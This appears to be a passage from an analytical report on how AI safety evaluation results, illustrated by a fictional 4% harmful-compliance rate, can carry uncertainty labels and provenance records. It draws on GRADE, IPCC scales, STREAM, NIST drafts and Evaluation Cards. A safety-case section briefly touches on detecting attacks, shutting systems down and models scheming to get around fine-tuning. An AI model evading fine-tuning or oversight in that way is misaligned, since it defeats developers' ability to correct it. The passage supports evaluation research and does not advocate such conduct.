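Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five kinds of problem. The studies may be at risk of bias, their results may be imprecise or inconsistent, or their patients and treatments may differ from the ones in question (indirectness). Researchers may also have left unfavourable results unpublished (publication bias). *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a series of papers on the system's essentials, advises reviewers to suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small studies funded by industry. It also lets them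 raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies that show a large effect.

The rule for imprecision is especially relevant to safety tests. According to *Core GRADE 2* (2025), reviewers choose a threshold, such as the smallest benefit that would matter to patients, and lower their rating of the evidence if the 95% confidence interval crosses it.

The rating affects what doctors do. According to HIFA's *Final papers on GRADE*, a summary of the series, high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one.

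### "Epistemic status" notes

On rationalist blogs and forums such as LessWrong, many writers begin a post with a line headed "Epistemic status". It might read "speculative, written in an evening" or "fairly confident, I have worked on this for years". Most follow no scale or rule, but a few, such as the essayist Gwern Branwen, use a fixed list of terms.

Writers can use these notes to report what the formal scales leave out, such as how much time they spent and whether anyone else checked the work. A developer could usefully write "one run, judge not yet compared with human raters" next to its 4%. But "fairly confident" could mean that the claim is probably true or that the evidence is good, a confusion the formal schemes are meant to prevent.

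### Two labels for the 4%

The invented developer's release rule depends on whether the true rate is below 5%. Under ICD 203, the staff would first state how likely that is. If the judge model were perfect and the staff had no earlier information about the model being tested, 20 flags in 500 answers would imply a probability of about 82%, which is "very likely" in ICD 203's terms but only "likely" in the IPCC's. In a separate sentence, the staff would probably express low confidence, because nobody has checked the judge. Doubts about the judge should also lower the probability somewhat, perhaps to ICD 203's "likely".

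GRADE was not designed for tests like this, so the staff would have to choose a starting level. Suppose they choose high, because they controlled the test conditions as researchers do in a trial. They would then rate the evidence down one level for imprecision, because the interval of 2.6% to 6.1% crosses the 5% threshold. They would rate it down a second level for risk of bias, because the judge might be wrong, and a third for indirectness, because real users may send different requests. The evidence would then be rated very low certainty.

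A reader could therefore see either "very likely" or "very low certainty" attached to the same claim. ICD 203's low confidence and GRADE's very low certainty partly express the same doubts, but the two schemes handle sample size differently. If the judge had flagged 10 answers instead of 20, the interval would be 1.1% to 3.6%. The GRADE rating would rise one level because the interval would no longer cross the threshold. Under ICD 203, the calculated likelihood would rise to "almost certain", but confidence would stay low because the judge's reliability would be as doubtful as before. The National Intelligence University calls that combination nonsensical, so the staff would have to use a more moderate likelihood.

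The choice of scheme could decide whether the model is released. A rule that the rate must be "likely" to be below 5% would allow the release, but a rule that requires at least moderate certainty would not.

### How readers interpret likelihood terms

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises an experiment that Budescu and his colleagues published in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. One randomly assigned group could consult the IPCC's table of numerical ranges for these phrases, while the other saw the range within the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

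In every sample, people understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" in one statement to mean about 70%. The share of estimates that fell within the IPCC's ranges was as follows:

| Term | IPCC range | With the table | With the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
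| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

Printing the range in the sentence roughly doubled the correct readings of the two extreme terms, but most people still gave a figure outside the printed range. Some may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of what the sentence meant. If so, the experiment somewhat overstates how badly people understand the terms, but a developer would face the same problem with readers who already distrust it.

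Budescu recommends always printing a range beside the term and changing the ranges to fit how people normally use the words. Researchers derived such ranges from American participants' answers and tested them on Australian and British participants. About 40% of estimates agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. A scale designed for English speakers may work less well elsewhere. *Lost in translation?*, for example, compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's meanings and varied more among themselves.

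Experts also often interpret the labels differently from their official definitions. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed contributors to IPCC reports and asked what range of probabilities different labels conveyed. For "likely" with high confidence, 50% of their answers fell within the official range, compared with 18% for "likely" with medium confidence. The figures for "very unlikely" were 42% and 20%.

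When confidence was only medium, the experts gave wider ranges, closer to 50%. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful estimate, but it means that even the people who write the reports do not treat the two scales separately. Many people who opened the survey skipped questions, so the results may not represent IPCC authors as a whole.

### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

A developer may worry that reporting an honest interval will make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

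In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.5 when it appeared alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement. The difference between the first two was small enough to be due to chance.

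Across all four experiments, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal statement reduced that trust by 0.21. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that unquantified statements lowered trust in the information more than ranges did.

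Some readers of a real article on the BBC website saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure slightly more uncertain than readers who saw only 3.9% did, but did not trust it or the statisticians measurably less. The word "estimated" alone did not noticeably affect how uncertain readers thought the figure was, so writing "an estimated 4%" in a system card probably conveys nothing about uncertainty to its readers.

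Readers who notice a range may still not take in how wide it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others, but this made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. The participants had nothing to compare the range with. A developer could print the 5% threshold beside the interval of 2.6% to 6.1%, so that readers can see that the threshold lies inside the interval.

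### Telling people that the evidence is weak

GRADE reviewers rate the quality of the evidence, which confidence intervals do not measure, and present the rating next to the size of each effect in "summary of findings" tables. Some researchers have compared formats for these tables, but *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that there has been less research on how people react to the rating itself.

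Two randomised trials with 2,140 American adults tested how people respond to labels for the quality of evidence. Participants saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. The numbers were the same for everyone, but some versions described the evidence as "low" quality and others as "high". In the first trial, participants rated the information's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.1 with the "low" label and 4.7 with the "high" one. People who saw "low" also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it.

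Schneider and colleagues also compared the labels with no label. A "low" label reduced trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but a "high" label made no significant difference. People had apparently assumed that unlabelled evidence was good. If readers of system cards make the same assumption, they will trust the bare "4%" even though nobody has shown them that the evidence for it is good. The experiment tested members of the public on a health topic, so officials who read many system cards may be more sceptical.

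This result also gives developers a reason to avoid labels. A "high" label gains them little trust, and a "low" label loses them some.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a developer could be in such an argument. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

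One part of their version claims that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five days and shutting the system down within one more day. The researchers also wrote out the argument's implicit assumptions, such as that no delay occurs between the steps, which brings the total to seven components.

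If *p*ᵢ is the probability that component *i* holds, and all the components are independent and necessary, the confidence in the whole claim is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts them from one:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]

This lower limit holds even if the doubts are related. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three steps, and further doubts about the assumptions, multiplication gave about 20% and the cautious method gave zero. For the whole claim to reach 95%, each of the seven components needs a probability of about 99.3% by either method.

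Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to justify 99.3%, particularly for a prediction such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. A full safety case has many more components. The requirement would be less severe if several independent arguments supported the same claim, because one could fail without undermining the others. A developer could also make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as that the probability of harm above a certain amount is at most a stated value.

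### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probabilities for such components by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, playing 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered each question in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues gave more weight in the final figure to instances whose estimates changed less between rounds.

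The researchers tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the website's users, even though the users' forecasts came from just before each question closed and could take account of recent news.

The panel then estimated how likely various objections to the cyber safety case were to hold. It gave 71% to the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut systems down. The lowest figure was 19%, for models scheming to get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

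This repeatability helps outsiders check the calculation, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are right. Fifty instances of one model probably share most of its mistakes, just as repeated runs of a judge model reproduce the same errors. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40% of the events happen, a forecaster who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly calibrated, and the panel's forecasts were less extreme than those of the Metaculus users. Unlike the Metaculus questions, objections to a safety case may never get a clear answer, in which case nobody can check the panel's record on them.

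Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is difficult to quantify, but that trying can improve a safety case. I think that improvement is the main reason to try. A developer who sees 60% next to "detects all novel attacks within one day" learns where the argument is weakest, which is useful even if the real figure is 45% or 75%.

### Levels of maturity

Another proposal, *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), rates a system on five dimensions. One is how well the system's performance is known, which it grades on four levels. Most of the researchers work at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US national laboratories.

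| Level | What evaluators know about performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or nobody can know it |
| 2 | Performance on at least one task similar to the target task |
| 3 | Performance on the target task itself, from systematic tests, with at least one relevant measure of uncertainty |
| 4 | Performance on every relevant dimension, the sources and size of the uncertainty, and how well people do when they use the system |

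A system receives a level only if it meets all the criteria for that level. A high level does not mean that the system performs well. A model that complies with 30% of harmful requests could be at level 3, while a model whose compliance rate is near zero but unknown would be at level 1. Steinmetz and colleagues regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and lower levels as adequate for many purposes.

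If the target task is refusing the requests that real users send, the 4% would be at level 2 even with an error bar, because the developer tested only similar requests. But if the developer defined the target task as refusing these 500 requests, the same test with an error bar could qualify for level 3. A maturity level therefore means little unless the label also names the target task.

Caban's minimum levels of agreement between raters cover only the reliability of the ratings, while GRADE also covers indirectness and imprecision. A developer could combine the two by lowering a result's GRADE rating whenever its judge's level of agreement falls below Caban's minimum.

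### Three objections to labels

A one-word confidence label can hide the reasons for it. "Low certainty" could mean that the sample was small, which the developer can fix in an afternoon, or that the requests bear no relation to real misuse. One IPCC author told Kause and colleagues that evidence and agreement cannot "be squashed into a single confidence statement". The IPCC's traceable accounts and GRADE's reasons for each change in rating mostly solve this problem for readers who look them up. Many readers will see only the label, so the main reason should be next to it, as in "low certainty: judge not checked".

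Critics also say that labels imply false precision. The National Intelligence University reports this complaint about confidence levels, which use statistical language for judgements that involve no statistics. The 99.3% in the safety case is open to the same criticism, since nobody can tell 99.3% from 98% for a claim about how executives will behave. But leaving out the number does not remove the problem. Budescu's participants turned the words into numbers anyway, usually the wrong ones. Giving a wide range such as 55–80% is more honest than writing only "likely" or 67%. Where the evidence is too weak even for a range, developers can follow the IPCC and describe the evidence without giving a probability.

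The third objection is that developers will give themselves better and better labels, because they profit from releasing models. Barrett and colleagues point out that someone who builds a safety case for their own system is trying to reach a particular conclusion, which can distort their judgement even if they are honest. The pressure to inflate a label grows if a release depends on it, as recommendations do in GRADE.

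Labels seem to drift even without a commercial motive. Kause and colleagues cite research showing that the IPCC has used high confidence levels more often since its first report in 1990. This increase does not prove that authors have inflated their labels, because climate science has improved since then and authors may leave out low-confidence findings. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, also finds growing use of confidence terms and describes earlier criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently. In US intelligence, analysts appear to choose "moderate" by default, which makes the label nearly useless.

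Fixed rules limit drift in confidence ratings. Under GRADE, staff must lower the rating by one level when an interval crosses the threshold, whatever they would prefer, although they can still argue about the starting level or whether the judge is biased. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each team member write down an assessment before the group discusses it, since groups tend to converge and become overconfident. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose task is to find flaws, much as a prosecutor counters the defence.

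Outsiders can also check labels against what happens later. They can check likelihood labels by counting how many of the claims a developer called "very likely" came true. Confidence labels are harder to score, but a developer that rated 20 results "high certainty" and then had to withdraw six would have difficulty defending its other "high certainty" ratings.

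## Structured records of where a number came from

A developer that labels its own evidence "high certainty" asks readers to accept its judgement. A provenance record lists facts that someone could check, namely who produced a number, with which instrument, on which version of the model and under which settings. For the 4%, a label might read "low certainty: judge not checked". The record would instead contain "judge compared with human raters: no", and readers could decide how much that matters.

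Records are harder to inflate than labels because a developer can call weak evidence "moderate" just by judging it generously, whereas inflating a record requires a false statement, such as reporting a comparison with human raters that never took place. If the records are in a standard format, a computer can also find every number that came from a faulty instrument. When METR discovered the mistaken penalty in its fitting program in March 2026, anyone who had stored the program's version beside each time horizon could have identified the wrong figures immediately.

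### A reporting standard for dangerous abilities

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities in system cards. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, covering the threat a test addresses, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Not all 28 apply to every test, because some are only for human graders and others only for judge models.

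A developer earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For full credit on one, it has to state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before or after the test. Another criterion covers the conditions that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered them beforehand. Two more cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about anything important.

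The points measure disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders the information they need to notice the flaws. One checklist item is for stating whether anyone compared the judge model with human graders or other judges. A developer could satisfy the item's wording by admitting that nobody had.

Under STREAM, information counts only if it is in the system card itself. If a benchmark's paper reports human performance, the developer has to repeat the result in its card. This is more work for the developer, but readers don't have to search other documents. The first version of STREAM does not cover refusal tests, though most of its questions also make sense for the 4%.

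### Government guidance

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary and broader. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In the third part, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. NIST also lists the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

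The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to also recommend reporting how results vary between runs. They had tested 14 models, running each task five times. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one with the same average score that fails different tasks each time. A list of the requests flagged in each of five runs would show the hypothetical developer whether the same 20 requests always succeed or many requests succeed occasionally.

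The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's list of updates still had no final version. The agency has since issued a separate draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) For the reports, the AAIMES Network points evaluators to a template from NIST's AI centre, but says templates must stay flexible.

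*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the AAIMES Network), gives more specific advice on record-keeping. The Network tells outside evaluators to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge. They should also record the model version, the exact version of the testing code, all settings and which company ran the model, since the same model's capabilities may differ materially between companies. Each log should have a tag showing whether it comes from a debugging run, a development run or the final test.

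The Network also wants evaluators to tune their prompts and settings on different questions from the ones they use for the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test, but it says the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentages. If the developer divided its 500 requests in these proportions, the reported figure might come from only 125 of them. Five flags among 125 would still be 4%, but the interval would run from 1.7% to 9.0%.

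This guidance does not cover refusal tests or how to interpret results. The developer could still borrow its rules for keeping logs, but would get no advice on whether 4% is low enough.

### A shared database of results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. It combines a standard format for evaluation data with a public repository of results. According to *Evaluation Cards*, the format accepts both overall scores and individual answers, and software converts the output of common testing programs into it. One field records whether the developer, an outside party or both together ran the evaluation. Others record the prompt template and the settings used to generate the model's answers.

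The coalition followed it in June 2026 with Evaluation Cards, which combines these results with facts about the models and descriptions of the benchmarks. A language model writes the descriptions from the benchmarks' papers and online documentation. The coalition based the design on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

Leaderboards usually store a result as a model, a benchmark name and a score. Evaluation Cards replaces the benchmark name with a path of up to five levels:

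1. the family, a group of related benchmarks
2. the composite, a named collection that combines several benchmarks (if the result belongs to one)
3. the benchmark itself
4. the split, a part of the benchmark such as its algebra questions
5. the metric, which is the scoring rule

For example, a reader might see the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The structured record shows that this number is the accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family that belongs to a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. The score therefore covers only one part of one version of MATH.

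For the 4%, the family would be refusal tests, and the benchmark would be the developer's own request set. The splits could be fraud and weapons, and the metric would be the share of answers that the judge grades at or above the cutoff. With 18 of the 20 flags among the 250 weapons requests, the record would list a 7.2% rate for that split.

To combine or compare results from different places, the software also has to recognise that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" can be names for the same model. This carries some risk, because "gpt-4-0613" refers to one dated version, while the other names may cover several.

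### The four signals

The software then computes four signals, which are meant to show readers what they can do with a result.

| Signal | What the software checks | What the reader gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and maximum answer length; for agents, also the testing software, plan and limits | A warning and a list of missing settings | Ignores random seeds and hardware |
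| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information | A score from 0 to 1 | Does not measure the quality of the information |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and which risks the benchmark's description mentions | A tag for the type of evaluator, a mark if several parties reported the result, and the risks | Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer |
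| Comparability | Whether two or more reports of a result differ by over 5%, and how their settings differ | Warnings that list the different settings | Uses one threshold for everything and ignores sampling variance |

The completeness score applies to a benchmark, while the other three signals apply to one model's result on one path. A missing setting in one report therefore does not count against other results from the same benchmark. "Provenance" has a narrower meaning here than in "provenance record" because the signal does not cover the instrument.

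The two basic settings, temperature and the limit on answer length, can affect the results of safety tests. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with 50 attempts per request, high randomness gave each request many chances to succeed. A low limit on answer length could hide harm if a model begins with a refusal and then helps anyway, because the limit might cut off the answer before the harmful part.

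Readers can choose between two views of the same record. Researchers get a list of missing settings, while an official using the summary view would read "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The coalition gives no letter grades or pass marks, so readers judge the results themselves. But the completeness score is close to a label, and someone could easily mistake 0.9 for a sign of a good benchmark.

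### What the audit found

The coalition applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric path, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result for agents lacked the evaluation plan and limits.

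The database had reports from both the developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers had filled in 0.0%.

Median completeness across the benchmarks was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%).

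These figures describe what reached the database, which may be much less than what people have published. If a developer states the temperature in a PDF that nobody has converted, the audit counts it as missing. The completeness figure is especially doubtful because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an automatically written description, and these descriptions supply much of the information on a benchmark's purpose and limitations. The median benchmark therefore probably has no description in the database, however well its designers documented it. *Evaluation Cards* argues that the gaps would persist on any platform that used the same sources. That may be true, but those sources could still omit published information.

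The divergence figure comes from very few results, and prominent models and benchmarks are more likely than obscure ones to have results from several organisations. Some of the differences may be due to chance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model has an even chance of getting each one right. Two runs with the same setup would differ by more than five percentage points about 44% of the time. Most models answer many questions more consistently than that, so chance probably explains a smaller share of the real differences, but the comparability signal does not measure that share.

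The same threshold is too coarse for low failure rates. *Evaluation Cards* gives an example warning about scores that diverge by 0.07, which suggests that 5% means five percentage points. If so, reports of 4% and 8% for the invented model would not trigger a warning, although only one passes the release rule.

Safety benchmarks had a smaller share of results reported only by the developer than other categories did, at 0.8% compared with 15.1% for agents. This may be because outsiders test safety more often, or because developers publish their own safety results in system cards and nobody enters them in the database.

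*Evaluation Cards* reports 101,843 results and 10 interviews in its abstract, but 101,955 results and 12 interviews in its main text. The difference of 112 results is too small to affect the main percentages. The database keeps growing, so the two result counts may come from different days. If so, a date beside each would have explained the difference.

Contributions may fill some gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* invites developers to submit results and settings, and anyone can report an error and cite a source. Results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account get a "verified" checkmark. The checkmark is good evidence of who submitted a number, but it does not show that anyone has rerun the test.

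### Claims that cannot be stronger than the disclosure

Even a complete record can accompany a conclusion that goes too far. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the conclusion according to how much the researchers disclose. Their rules would apply to NeurIPS submissions that claim a frontier model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. "The rate is below 5%, so the model is fit for release" would be a safety claim, but "the judge flagged 4% of answers" only describes a result.

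Researchers would list every such claim in a claim inventory, along with the materials needed to check it. They would also state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, which safeguards and other components were active, and what uncertainty remains, including the judge's error rates. Each claim would belong to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What researchers provide | What the claim can support |
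|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Publication adds no material risk | Requests, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| 2. Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only; it cannot justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold |

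It seems right that developers should not be able to use a Tier 3 claim to justify a release, because readers cannot tell whether the evidence behind it is good. This may seem unfair to a developer with excellent evidence about a very dangerous ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues also let reviewers challenge a developer's choice of tier, because otherwise any developer could avoid scrutiny by declaring its materials too sensitive.

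An invented paper illustrates the second tier. It claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 requests, but according to its scope statement, nobody had estimated the judge's error rate. An honest entry like this warns readers, but they still cannot correct the result. Confidential reviewers could correct it only if they also had human labels for some of the answers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest starting with five questions on the conference's existing checklist, one of which asks for the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim. In the second year, a confidential panel would begin reviewing at most five papers per cycle. From the third year, accepted papers would carry labels such as "Confidentially Reviewed". If authors claimed the second tier in bad faith, the conference would reject their paper without review.

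Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that developers do not need NeurIPS by arguing that developers still submit important work there because peer review gives it legitimacy. This is reasonable for research papers, but most release decisions depend on system cards, which developers publish themselves. The tiers could affect those decisions only if developers, regulators or outside evaluators also used them for system cards.

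### Two reasons for secrecy

The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold some material because it is dangerous, and some test questions because they could end up in training data.

For dangerous material, the Network recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. The public can still learn how the evaluators made and checked the test set, and perhaps see harmless examples. Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for leaving out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party and includes that party's statement in the system card. The value of such a statement depends on what the party examined. A statement that the party received the 500 requests is much weaker than a statement that it labelled a random sample of the answers and agreed with the judge on most of them.

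When test questions are at risk of contamination, the Network advises evaluators to keep a large proportion of them private, since developers can use published questions to generate similar training data. If the invented developer had published half of its requests a year earlier, it could compare the results on the two halves. Finding 4 flags among the 250 public requests and 16 among the 250 private ones would suggest that the model had learned the public requests, since a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

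An outside body can also write and keep the questions. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a NIST programme announced in July will grade models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the models will not see the data beforehand, and the first tests will cover models that process images as well as text. Blind tests make contamination much less likely. But if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so reusing them requires some trust that the developer has not kept them.

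The developer needs to keep its request set secret to prevent contamination only until it retires the set. It could then publish the requests about fraud and keep only the dangerous ones about weapons private. Before then, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A later reviewer could use the hash to confirm that the file contains the requests behind the 4%.

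### A record for the 4%

The table below shows what the invented developer's system card contains now and what a full record might contain. The new entries, like the original result, are fictional.

| Field | System card now | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 4% (20 of 500) | 20 of 500; 95% interval 2.6% to 6.1% |
| Model | Product name | Exact release version, with the filters that users get |
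| Requests | "Harmful requests" | Version 1 of the developer's set, each written separately: 250 on fraud (2 flags) and 250 on weapons (18 flags) |
| Settings | Not given | Temperature, maximum answer length, one attempt per request |
| Judge | "A judge model" | Name, version and prompt; counts grades of 3 or more out of 5 |
| Evaluator | Developer | Developer; no outside test |
| Calibration evidence | Not given | In March, three trained raters labelled 1,100 answers from this model; judge's sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98; corrected rate 2.6%, range about 0% to 5.1% |
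| Validation evidence | Not given | A version without safeguards scored 90%; nobody has compared the requests with real misuse |
| Planned or exploratory | Not given | Planned: requests, cutoff and release rule registered a month before the test |
| Valid range | Not given | Single messages in English; readings of 2% or less are indistinguishable from zero |
| Access | Not given | A government institute holds the requests; hash published |

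Existing proposals already mostly cover the first six rows. Software can copy many of these facts from test logs, which matters because, according to *Evaluation Cards*, people have not widely adopted documentation they have to fill in by hand. The next four rows require more work, and the proposals cover them less fully.

Calibration is the best covered of the four. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether the developer compared its judge with other graders, the International Network tells evaluators to validate the judge on a representative sample, and Vishwarupe and colleagues include the judge's error rates in the scope statement. But a developer could meet the first two requests with a single agreement figure, so the record should include the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of answers used to calculate each.

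Reporting standards usually ask for an argument that a test is valid. STREAM gives full credit to a developer who briefly justifies why the test is a suitable measure and mentions any major limitations. The framework behind Evaluation Cards also includes validity, but a completeness score cannot show whether a benchmark's designers had good evidence of validity. A separate field for evidence would show when a developer has only an argument. The entry in the example makes clear that nobody knows how the 4% relates to misuse.

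Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistration, but the audit found it filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks. The International Network's tags for debugging, development and final runs are also useful, though someone may still have chosen the analysis of a final run after seeing the answers. An entry of "planned" or "exploratory" should therefore link to the dated plan and state how many other runs the developer made.

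The valid range, the least familiar entry, states the conditions and readings for which the developer has shown that the instrument works. METR gave a limit of this kind when it noted that its old task suite was unreliable above 16 hours. STREAM's scores for ruling an ability in or out are related, but they concern what to conclude from a reading. The invented judge has a specificity of 0.98, so it wrongly flags about 2% of harmless answers and would report about 2% even for a model that never complied. That sets the lower limit of its valid range. If a later model scored 1.5%, the developer could not claim that it was safer than one that scored 2%.

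Readers of the full record could reach different conclusions. The observed rate satisfies the release rule as the developer registered it. An official who wanted the whole corrected range below 5% would find that its upper end is slightly too high, at 5.1%. An official mainly worried about weapons would probably ask why the rule applied to all 500 requests together.

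## Whether such records improve decisions about frontier models

Producing a record like this takes work, and the people who pay for it will want to know whether it leads to better decisions. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. A record shows how good the instrument behind a number is.
2. The people who decide about a model read the record and understand it.
3. The quality of the instrument sometimes changes which decision is best.
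4. Those people are free to act on what they learn.
5. The record is true.

If an official has no power to stop a release, even an excellent record will not change the outcome. A false record can lead to a worse decision than no record.

### What a record reveals, and to whom

Records convey some aspects of a measurement's quality much better than others. If a record gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, an official can work out whether a measured rate of 4% corresponds to a true rate of 2.6% or 8%. There is no comparable figure for validity, so the most useful entry may be a statement that nobody has compared the test requests with real misuse.

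Openness doesn't make a result sound either. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review, describes a check of 25 psychology articles whose authors had earned a badge for sharing their data. The checkers reproduced the published numbers for nine articles on their own and for six more with the authors' help, but could not fully reproduce those in the other ten. The main obstacle was that the articles did not explain the analysis clearly. Readers would have much the same trouble reproducing a developer's result if the developer published all 500 answers but not the judge's prompt and cutoff.

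Decision-makers may also struggle to understand a record, given how badly people misread the IPCC's likelihood terms. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, cite research in which highly technical results with little context left decision-makers less sure what to do. Their example is an "11% hallucination rate", which is rarely reported with what the 11% is a share of, or for which users. The policy staff interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* all wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical detail. For the 4% figure, a takeaway might be "The true rate could be anywhere from about 0% to 5.1%, and the limit is 5%."

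### When the quality of a test changes the best choice

Decision theorists define the value of information as the amount by which it improves the expected outcome of a decision. Information that would not change the decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and an official has to release or hold each one. Releasing a dangerous model costs 200 units, and holding a safe one costs 10 in lost benefits. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If the chance of danger is *p*, releasing costs 200*p* on average and holding costs 10(1 − *p*), so the official should hold the model when

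*p* > 10/210 ≈ 4.8%

Without any test, the chance of danger is 10%, so the official would hold every model.

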